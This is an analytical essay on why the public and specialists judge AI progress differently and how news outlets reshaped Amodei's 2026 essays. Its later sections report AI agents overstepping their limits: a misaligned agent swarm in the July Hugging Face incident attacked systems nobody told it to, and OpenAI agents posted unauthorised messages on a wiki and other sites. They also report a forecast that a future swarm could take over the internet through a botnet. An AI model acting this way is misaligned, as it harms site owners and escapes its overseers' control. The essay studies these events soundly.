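Specialists can also be misled, because they often follow benchmark scores. Testers usually obtain these scores by connecting to a model directly instead of through the chatbot that customers use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) audited seven models from three companies and found that scores from direct connections do not reliably carry over to the chatbots. The researchers could not confirm that the companies served the same model both ways. If the companies did not, a specialist quoting a score and a customer complaining about the chatbot may be talking about different systems with the same name.

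### Progress that few people can judge

Karpathy's second explanation is that even a person who pays $200 a month for the best model could miss most of the recent progress, because some fields are improving faster than others. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Tests can show whether a program works, but no comparable test exists for a letter of condolence. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that checkable fields are therefore improving faster than writing or advice. Karpathy also thinks companies concentrate on the checkable fields because business customers pay more for them.

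Mathematics is an extreme example of this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted that about 45 per cent came with proofs that a computer could check.

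On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether, for every rule of a standard kind that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space, there is a smaller space inside, larger than a single point, whose points the rule never moves outside it. The paper gives a rule with no such smaller space, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. A LessWrong contributor, djbinder, estimated in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

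Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She got a clear, polite email in 2024, and she gets much the same in December 2026, perhaps with fewer stock phrases, because the task leaves almost no room for AI's improvement to show. If she reads that AI has settled the invariant subspace problem, she has to take a mathematician's word that this was hard. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, so "AI is good at maths" may not sound like news to her.

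This is the most convincing explanation for why people who use AI regularly can still miss how much it has improved. However, it does not explain why the public gave AI better odds than the experts did on the Millennium Prize Problems. Perhaps people who do not know how hard a problem is find it easier to believe that a computer will solve it.

### Education and the knowledge gap hypothesis

More news coverage of AI could widen the awareness gap, according to the knowledge gap hypothesis. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970), the Minnesota researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed that when the media carry more information about a subject, people of higher social and economic status acquire it faster, so the gap can widen even if everyone learns something. The researchers used education as their measure of status. Some of their evidence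 came from American polls between 1949 and 1965 on whether people would ever reach the moon. Belief grew in every group, but more among people with more schooling.

Later tests have supported only part of the hypothesis. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Yoori Hwang and Se-Hoon Jeong statistically combined 35 years of studies. They found that better-educated people usually knew more about subjects in the news, with a moderate correlation of about 0.28 between education and knowledge, but this gap did not reliably grow over time or with more publicity.

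The data on AI are similarly mixed. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that AI use rose with each level of education. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that groups with less education made the biggest gains in use between April and August 2025. These reports measure use, which is only a rough guide to knowledge.

The hypothesis also divides people differently from the awareness gap, which places a lawyer with two degrees who uses a chatbot only to tidy up letters in the general public. On LEAP's question about AI's importance, the difference between superforecasters and the public doubled during months of heavy news coverage, which resembles the widening that the hypothesis predicts. But news coverage may not be the cause, since superforecasters are unusually good at revising their forecasts.

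### Evidence on the sceptics' side

These explanations all assume that specialists see AI correctly and the public needs to catch up. Sharon Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, disputed that assumption in December 2025. She found AI incredibly impressive and used it every day. But people worried about jobs, costs and who would benefit, and she called their scepticism "a rational response" to what was at stake.

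There is also good evidence for doubts about the technology itself. Leading models still guess when they do not know the answer. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 per cent gives about 18 wrong answers and does not guess on the other 12 or so. In October the rate was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so two careful people using different chatbots could reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can be trusted.

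It is harder to find out how often people notice the errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 per cent said they checked its output at least sometimes. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and the survey did not test whether they caught any mistakes. Eleven per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious, but a plausible mistake would not prompt them to check.

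In the survey, users and non-users were about equally aware that generative AI makes mistakes, so the results do not suggest that people doubt AI because they have never used it. People who described themselves as very familiar with generative AI had 2.64 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people unfamiliar with it, after adjustment for factors such as use and concern. They also had 2.34 times the odds of trusting its results. A person who knows which answers need checking could hold both views.

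Gains in output have also been smaller than gains in activity. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to use the result. In the Ipsos poll, 74 per cent of employed AI users said that AI had not taken over any part of their job. Workers who have heard for three years that AI will transform their offices, but have seen little change, have evidence for their doubts.

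Some specialists also have doubts about AI progress. Six months before his thread, Karpathy said that artificial general intelligence was at least a decade away and that many companies exaggerated what their agents could do (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, Mollick told an audience of corporate leaders that "nobody knows anything", including the AI companies he talks to (Fortune, 2026).

These are strong reasons to doubt that AI is reliable or will soon make everyone richer, but weaker reasons to think it has stopped improving. A chatbot may invent a court case in the same week that the same company's models prove theorems. Mollick told Sana Labs, which sells AI software, that error rates had fallen but not to zero, and that models could now do several hours of work independently.

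### Who becomes a specialist

Specialists differ from the public even before they study AI, because people who think a technology will matter are more likely to study it or join a company that builds it. Like the data scientist in the Axios column, they then work with colleagues who made the same choice. Many also have salaries or shares that depend on AI's success, which is one reason some people suspect the companies' warnings are marketing.

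Money does not seem to explain much of the difference in forecasts. If it did, LEAP's industry staff would have expected clearly faster progress than its academics and policy researchers, and they did not. Self-selection is harder to rule out, because the academics also chose to work on AI. The best check is the superforecasters, who are known for forecasting many subjects. They also expected AI to be more important, and to do better on long software tasks, than the public did. They were less excited than the experts on some other questions, which suggests that enthusiasm accounts for part of the gap.

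### The deficit model

People who want to close the awareness gap often hope that doing so will also make the public like AI more. This hope relies on the deficit model, which assumes that people doubt a technology because they lack knowledge and that information will remove their doubt. Social scientists have criticised this model for decades.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, came to distrust scientists after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Rain deposited radioactive caesium on the farmers' hills, and the government restricted sheep sales. Officials expected the contamination to pass within weeks because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, it stayed available to plants, and the restrictions lasted for years. More lectures on radiation would not have helped, because the farmers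 distrusted the scientists for being wrong about the soil and ignoring what farmers knew about how sheep graze.

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 nationally representative surveys, carried out in 40 countries since 1989, to measure how closely knowledge of science is related to attitudes towards it. After allowing for differences between countries and for respondents' age, sex and education, they found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. The correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The relationship varied little between countries but more between fields of science. The correlation is positive, as the deficit model predicts, but far too small to support the hope that teaching people facts will win them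 over. Surveys taken at one moment also cannot show that knowledge caused the approval.

Allum and colleagues' surveys were done long before chatbots and tested textbook science, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but newer polls are consistent with them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that adults under 50 were the most likely to use chatbots, yet 61 to 65 per cent of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that the public mainly feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could control it. Learning that AI agents can now work for hours without supervision is unlikely to reduce either fear.

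Better information may even increase the worry. The warnings of September 2026 came from people who knew the systems well.

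## How an executive's warning becomes a news story

Most people who heard the warnings of September 2026 got them from a headline, or from a story that one outlet had shortened from another's, rather than from the original text. An executive's words may pass through a reporter, an editor, a second outlet that buys the story, a translator and a friend who shares the link before they reach a reader, and each of them can leave something out.

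An essay from January 2026 is a useful example of this process because its full text and several later versions are public. Researchers have studied similar steps with press releases, agency copy, headlines and shared links. None of those studies concerns AI, so they are only a guide to how newsrooms and readers usually behave.

### The original text

On Monday 26 January, Anthropic's chief executive posted a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), on his own website. Amodei asked what people should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared in about 2027, and he listed five risks. AI systems might pursue dangerous aims of their own, individuals might use them to kill on a huge scale, and governments or companies might use them to seize power. Large numbers of workers might lose their jobs, and very rapid scientific change might bring dangers that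 nobody has foreseen.

Before he got to the risks, Amodei set out rules for discussing them. One was to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He thought sensational voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash inevitable. He also acknowledged that his concerns might prove unfounded, and he wanted any regulation to impose the least burden necessary.

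The sentence that became a headline, "Humanity needs to wake up", comes later in the introduction, after Amodei complains that many US policymakers deny or ignore the risks. He immediately added that people could overcome the risks if they acted decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good". In a footnote, he wrote that the public, unlike policymakers, already seemed very concerned. A reporter could quote him accurately and make him sound either alarmed or measured. But he wrote the alarming sentences himself, and he called the essay an attempt to "jolt people awake".

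Journalists often get the blame for exaggeration that began with their source. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, claims of cause and effect based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells.

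| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases misled the journalists. The same scientists may have exaggerated in interviews too. Still, when the press release was accurate, most of the news stories were as well.

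Exaggerating the advice in a press release did not clearly lead to more coverage. Newspapers picked up 59 per cent of press releases with exaggerated advice and 52 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Caveats did not clearly reduce coverage either. Among press releases about causes, 69 per cent of those with a caveat got coverage, against 51 per cent of those without. Few press releases had caveats, so that difference could be chance too.

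The comparison with Amodei is loose, because there is no scientific paper to check a forecast about 2027 against. He also put the reassurance right after the striking claim, as careful press officers should, but neither Axios nor the Financial Times quoted the reassurance.

### The advance copy

Axios had the essay before publication. Sources often give outlets an early copy so that a story can appear when the text does. This gives the reporter time to read the whole text, which in this case takes more than an hour, and lets the source choose who reports it first. Other outlets start later and may model their coverage on the first story.

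The Axios story opened with Amodei warning of the imminent "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without smart, speedy intervention. The quoted words come from his passage on avoiding doomerism, where he wrote that the world was closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. Axios added "imminent". The essay gives grounds for and against that word, which a one-sentence lead had no room to explain. In the same set of rules, Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time. But Axios could defend the word because, near the end of the essay, he hoped to convince people of the "imminence" of the issue.

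Axios also ran a block of quotations about terrorism, with ellipses marking the cuts. One quoted sentence, on how unpredictable disturbed individuals are, comes from what Amodei called the best objection to his own fear. The objection is that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of work on a biological weapon. He then rejected this as flimsy protection, but Axios's readers could not tell that he had raised it. Axios did report that he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became possible.

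The story included more than Amodei's warnings. It reported that he was optimistic if AI leaders and governments were candid and took the threats more seriously, and it kept his remark that continued exponential progress was "not certain". It did not mention doomerism. The only one of his remedies it quoted was the duty of wealthy people to help, leaving out transparency laws and taxes. It closed with the "wake up" sentence and another, from almost the end of the essay, about how hard the coming years would be. In the essay, the next sentence explains why Amodei believes "we can win".

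### The reporter's lead and quotations

News stories usually put the main claims first and the details in descending order of importance, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. It suits readers who stop early and editors who cut from the bottom, but it makes a qualification in the tenth paragraph easy to lose.

The Financial Times' account of the essay is available in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, a reprint of under 700 words, or about 3 per cent of the essay's length. It opened with the "wake up" line and moved on to risks ranging from job losses to bioterrorism. Three of its quotations lost their context on the way:

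- The story reported that individuals might develop biological weapons capable of "destroying all life on Earth". Amodei wrote those words about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things, which existing creatures might be unable to break down. He noted that scientists were very uncertain about it, and that only an AI model far more capable than any in existence might speed up its creation.
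- A quotation about a "disturbed loner" who "will now be elevated" to the ability of an expert virologist joined two sentences that stand several paragraphs apart. Between them, Amodei had written only that AI "could" remove the barrier.
- The phrase "go rogue and overpower humanity" comes from a sentence in which he asked readers to suppose that people had already solved that problem.

Amodei does worry about all three, and he discusses AI acting against human interests at length. But the news coverage turned his account of possible chains of events into a list of things AI might do.

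Lack of space explains much of this, and deadlines probably explain some of the rest, since a striking phrase is quicker to find than the argument around it. Quoting is also safer, because a bad summary of a forecast is the newspaper's own mistake, while an exact quotation is easy to defend against a complaint. Amodei seems to have been cautious too, accusing "some AI companies" of negligence over the sexualisation of children without naming any. The Financial Times was clearer on this point, telling readers that he was making a veiled reference to the controversy over Musk's Grok.

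The other filter is news value, or what makes editors think people will want to read a story. Newness is part of it, and by that test the risks in Amodei's essay were a poor choice for the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted in Fortune that Amodei had warned of the same dangers for years, though now in starker language. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy. They included higher taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and ways for businesses to reassign staff instead of dismissing them. Amodei also reported that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

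A warning's news value also depends on what else happens that week. Kahn recalled that a few days earlier, on stage at Davos, Amodei had predicted the loss of entry-level office jobs, but Donald Trump's speech there had overshadowed him.

### The headline

At most newspapers, an editor rather than the reporter writes the headline, with room for about ten words. An Irish Times reporter wrote of "potentially catastrophic risks" from powerful AI "in the years to come", which was shortened to "AI dangers" in the headline. The line underneath included the missing words, but people who saw only the headline could not tell whether Amodei meant today's AI or a later kind.

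Headlines simplified his forecast about jobs in the same way. Kahn wrote that they had focused on a prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will be eliminated" within one to five years. In the essay, Amodei wrote of AI disrupting these jobs, or possibly displacing them. A disrupted job may still exist in a different form, although Amodei clearly expected many people to be out of work. He also complained that after his 2025 warning, some people had missed the time range and thought he was describing job losses that had already happened.

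Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested how misleading headlines affect people who go on to read the article. In their first experiment, the headlines stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of factual articles remembered details that matched the headline, such as a falling burglary rate, better than an opposite trend. But they still drew sound conclusions, because they noticed the mismatch and allowed for it. A later paper, *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, cites the experiments as evidence that false impressions can linger even after an article corrects them.

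Readers can make that correction only if they open the article, and many people who pass articles on do not. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. People had not clicked on about 75 per cent of the links they forwarded. Political partisans did this more than neutral users. Some may have read the article elsewhere, so the proportion forwarded unread is probably lower. Even so, the sender and the recipient are likely to see only the headline of many stories.

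### Reprints, translations and summaries

A story's first version matters more when other outlets reuse it. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) measured how much Dutch outlets reuse articles from ANP, the main Dutch news agency. The study compared all 119,452 articles ANP published in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three national newspapers, their websites and the news site Nu.nl. A program counted an article as agency-based if it shared most of its words with something ANP had published that day or in the previous two days.

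By this measure, 68 per cent of the online news came from ANP, and at Nu.nl the share was 75 per cent. In print it was 16 per cent at de Volkskrant, a quality paper, 12 per cent at the popular De Telegraaf and 48 per cent at the free paper Metro. The online versions were usually shorter than the agency's, with at most a word or two rephrased. Most outlets credited ANP nearly every time, but De Telegraaf never did. The sample excluded the websites' paid articles, which may contain more original reporting. An earlier study of political news, *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers*, also found that Dutch online newspapers depended heavily on ANP and resembled one another as a result.

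An outlet that only shortens a story repeats its errors without adding new ones. The Romanian agency Mediafax published a translation of the Financial Times story at about half its length, crediting the newspaper. It cut the paragraphs on Trump's policies, Grok and the 2023 British safety summit, which had explained the essay's timing. It kept all three quotations that had lost their context. The "disturbed loner" became an unstable, solitary individual, and his plague became a pandemic. The Financial Times had joined two sentences with a word in square brackets, and Mediafax dropped the brackets. The result looked more like Amodei's own sentence, but a Romanian reader who searched the essay for it would not have found it.

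A short news story can keep a warning's caveats if the writer chooses to include them. Semafor covered the essay in four short paragraphs and reported in the second sentence that Amodei had warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. It also said that he thought disaster plausible but not inevitable, and it listed export controls on chips, safety research and transparency rules among his remedies. The Financial Times story was several times longer but left out his warning about doomerism.

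### Which AI risks reach the news

One essay cannot show which risks journalists usually cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined English-language news about AI in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Of the 31,252 articles they could download, 12,385 described at least one harm. They used the AI model GPT-4o to find the harms and sort them into seven categories, and checked its results against 300 examples they had classified by hand. The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered each of four categories. An article could count in more than one category.

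| Country | Jobs, inequality and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

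In September 2026, AI company employees stressed the danger of systems escaping human control, which belongs to a fifth category, on safety, failures and limitations. This category's share of coverage was highest in Israel, at 21.4 per cent, and the United States, at 20 per cent. Even those figures overstate how much coverage was about catastrophe, because the category also includes ordinary unreliability.

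In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2 per cent from left-leaning ones, but right-leaning outlets often worried about AI pushing a left-wing agenda, and left-leaning outlets about AI spreading far-right content. Jobs, inequality and the environment came up in 25.7 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles and 36.7 per cent of left-leaning outlets' articles. On safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on human extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards.

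These comparisons are limited because the right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 articles and the researchers could not download most of the articles they had identified, often due to paywalls. The Financial Times would be hard to include in such a sample because of its paywall.

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage of AI, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Much of that coverage amounted to publicity, but reporters who are used to treating a company's announcement as news will probably treat its chief executive's warning as news too. This may be why Amodei's essay spread further than similar arguments by academics.

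According to Allaham and colleagues, Brennen found that right-leaning British outlets stressed the economy and national security in their AI coverage, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

Coverage of AI's everyday uses is more positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 items about language models and health from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, published between December 2022 and December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. When the items mentioned a risk, it was usually inaccurate information, and few explained that a language model generates new text instead of retrieving it. That omission may help explain the misconception about ChatGPT found in the Searchlight poll.

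## The September 2026 essay compared with its news coverage

Amodei's September essay is easier to compare with its coverage than his January essay. It has about 3,800 words instead of 20,000, according to ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק דורש להאט את המרוץ לפיתוח AI*, a Hebrew report that cites CNN, and he used it to make a single case. The AP also rewrote its story several times on the day the essay appeared, and subscribers printed different versions. Comparing these versions shows what the agency included first, what it added later and how other editors used the story.

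### Amodei's argument

Amodei began with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then described a dilemma that Anthropic has faced since it began. If careful developers hold back, people lose the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology instead, but rushing is reckless. Anthropic had looked for a middle way by trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

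By September he no longer thought this was enough. Spending more on safety work does not help much if the models improve faster than the work does, so he wanted companies to slow the models' progress as well. The speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind.

He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He argued that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

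Amodei granted that the Hugging Face incident was easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he asked readers to imagine a swarm of agents just as misaligned as the one in July and much more capable. It would still attack things nobody had told it to attack, and it would be far better at doing so. Because AI was improving so quickly, he worried that 6 to 12 months later such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely and that is hard to get rid of. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

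Amodei's worry therefore depends on AI's abilities continuing to grow fast and misalignment staying about as bad as it was. He gave no calculation with the two figures, and he called the whole thing "my worry".

He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. There is good evidence that the July incident was not isolated. In a VentureBeat report, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, Franzen (2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier turned a nearly dormant German programmers' wiki into a message board, leaving roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised messages. Because all of those agents were OpenAI's,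 these cases are better evidence of a pattern at OpenAI than of an industry-wide problem. Anthropic's admissions about its own models are stronger evidence that the problem is industry-wide.

Amodei proposed a remedy he called pacing, in which companies would take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

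Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, but he now thought it did. The question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave, which gives researchers something to study. Amodei thought that an extra year or two, if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

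The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four ways the co-founder thought companies could use the extra time: running their operations more carefully, bringing models closer to human values, learning more about what happens inside them and testing them for longer. Slowing training would improve safety only if companies did this work instead of spending the extra months on new products.

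### The three steps

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors such as METR who would have ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier AI company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

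The evaluators matter for slowing down because a company has little reason to hold back if it suspects its competitors are only pretending to. Published reports do not remove that suspicion. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades AI companies on their documentation, thought this sentence helped her argument more than anything she had published that year.

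Next, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei thought companies should start setting standards voluntarily rather than wait for legislation.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account whether compliance could be verified. He did not want a slowdown to let China get ahead. The Indian Express reports that he also backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's output).

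Companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. Letting evaluators in was the only step Anthropic could take alone, and Franzen pointed out that this did not mean Anthropic was slowing its own training runs.

### The AP's early and final versions

The AP's story reached readers in at least three versions. The trade site Broadband Breakfast ran an early one as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026), and the Los Angeles Times ran one as *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Their texts are nearly the same, at fewer than 500 words. ABC News had a longer version, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), by 2.50 p.m. New York time. The final version, Choe's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), has about 1,000 words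 and went out at 8.04 p.m.

All of them open with a fair summary of the essay's argument that the industry should slow down so safety measures can catch up. The swarm appears in the second sentence. The table compares Amodei's main points with the early and final versions.

| Amodei's point | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| The industry should slow down | First sentence | First sentence |
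| AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer | Missing | Missing |
| AI's growing ability to build the next AI worries him | Missing | 18th paragraph |
| The Hugging Face incident worries him | Mentions the hack, but not as his reason | 19th paragraph |
| A swarm could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Second sentence | Second sentence |
| That swarm would be more capable than July's, and as misaligned | Missing | Missing |
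| It would use a botnet and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Missing | Missing |
| Similar incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic | Missing | Missing |
| Pacing does not mean halting | Missing | Missing |
| Slowing down made little sense in 2023 | Missing | Missing |
| An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Quoted | Quoted |
| Evaluators should work inside the companies | Reported in detail | Reported in detail |
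| Companies should agree on safety standards | Reported | Reported |
| Companies should agree on limits to the rate of progress | Only implied | Only implied |
| Democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments | Reported | Reported |

The AP reported Amodei's plan well, down to the evaluators' desks, badges and laptops. Its early version also covered what he feared, but not what had changed his mind. Broadband Breakfast and the Los Angeles Times left out the same explanation, so the AP probably had not written it yet, and the two outlets had not cut it.

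The AP had added both reasons by the afternoon. In the version on ABC News, AI's ability to improve itself comes in the ninth paragraph. By the evening, the AP had put new material above it, including OpenAI's postponed sale of shares, a statement by the UN human rights chief and a campaigner's comparison with Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. This moved it down to the 18th of 25 paragraphs, which many readers probably didn't reach.

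Even the final version of the AP story weakened what Amodei wrote about self-improvement. Choe reported that Amodei had grown more worried about AI's growing ability to improve itself and build the next generation, but left out his claim that this ability had already made progress drastically faster. That claim concerns one of the two beliefs that make up the awareness gap, how fast AI is improving now, and it came from the head of a company that can see the evidence. The story also left out the term "recursive self-improvement", but its plain description was clearer.

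The AP also left out the incidents at Anthropic. Its final version described Anthropic blocking criminals and other bad actors who tried to misuse its models, and OpenAI admitting that its system had hacked another company. A reader could easily conclude that the problem was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had the solution, although Amodei had called it a mistake to see the incident as one company's failure.

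Choe's version went back to 2023 by quoting Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which published that year's open letter. But it did not mention Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense then, so readers may see Amodei as a late convert to the campaigners' position.

### From slowing down to pausing

The AP left out Amodei's statement that pacing does not mean halting. This omission became a problem when other people summarised the AP's text. It seems minor in the text itself, which consistently refers to slowing down, because most people do not confuse slowing down with stopping.

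The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) printed the AP's final version beneath a summary that wrongly described Amodei as having "urged a pause long enough to improve alignment and reduce risk". The summary also described him as speaking in New York, although he had posted an essay on his website. Its writer apparently mistook the AP's dateline, which gives the place a story was filed from, for Amodei's location. That error is harmless, but it suggests that the writer was working only from the AP's copy, and nothing in that copy showed that "pause" was wrong.

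The Los Angeles Times wrote in its summary points that Amodei wanted the industry to "hit the brakes", which could mean either slowing down or stopping. VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article with an AI-generated picture of Amodei pressing a pause button, although Franzen explained that Anthropic was not immediately pausing anything.

The word matters because a pause and a slowdown invite different objections. The computing site Tom's Hardware ended its story, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, by arguing that halting AI development could backfire if less responsible companies or countries carried on. Amodei had not proposed a halt, and he had made much the same argument near the start of his essay. The first reader to comment wrote that AI development would not stop.

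### How the swarm sentence changed

Outlets changed the swarm sentence most in headlines and the summary lines beneath them, where they had least room. Axios published Berkowitz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* by 10.40 a.m., about two hours before the time shown on ABC News's page. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* used wording similar to Axios's in its summary line, and Fox LA's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could take over the internet within a year* credited the AP for some of its material.

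| Where the claim appeared | What could take over the internet | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | A more capable swarm, as misaligned as July's | "in 6–12 months" |
| Berkowitz, summary line | "agent swarms" | "as soon as six months from now" |
| AP, second sentence | A swarm that AI leads | Within six to 12 months |
| Los Angeles Times, summary points | Swarms that "increasingly powerful systems" coordinate | "soon" |
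| Franzen, first sentence | A more capable version of July's swarm | "within half a year" |
| CBS News, summary line | "swarms of rogue AI agents" | "in as little as six months" |
| Fox LA, headline | "AI" | "within a year" |

The dates differ less than they seem to. "As soon as six months" and "within a year" both fit Amodei's range of six to twelve months, although hurried readers of the first phrase will remember only the six. Franzen's "within half a year" is wrong because it puts the danger earlier than the earliest date in the essay. But his headline gave the right range, and he quoted the whole sentence further down, so his readers could check.

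The change to the sentence's subject is more serious. Amodei was writing about a group of agents with a particular fault and more ability than any group so far. Fox LA's headline replaced this with "AI", which most people would take to include the chatbot on their phone. The article covered the evaluators, the antitrust waivers and the resignations, but never mentioned a swarm of agents. In the headline experiments by Ecker and colleagues, readers of factual articles could allow for a skewed headline because the article gave them the facts. Fox LA's article left out the facts its readers needed to do the same.

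Most of the short versions also turned what a swarm could be capable of into what it could do. In the essay, misalignment gives readers a reason to expect that a swarm would use its capability. The AP kept the words "could be capable" but left out the misalignment. CBS conveyed some of it with "rogue", though in other ways that word describes the July agents badly.

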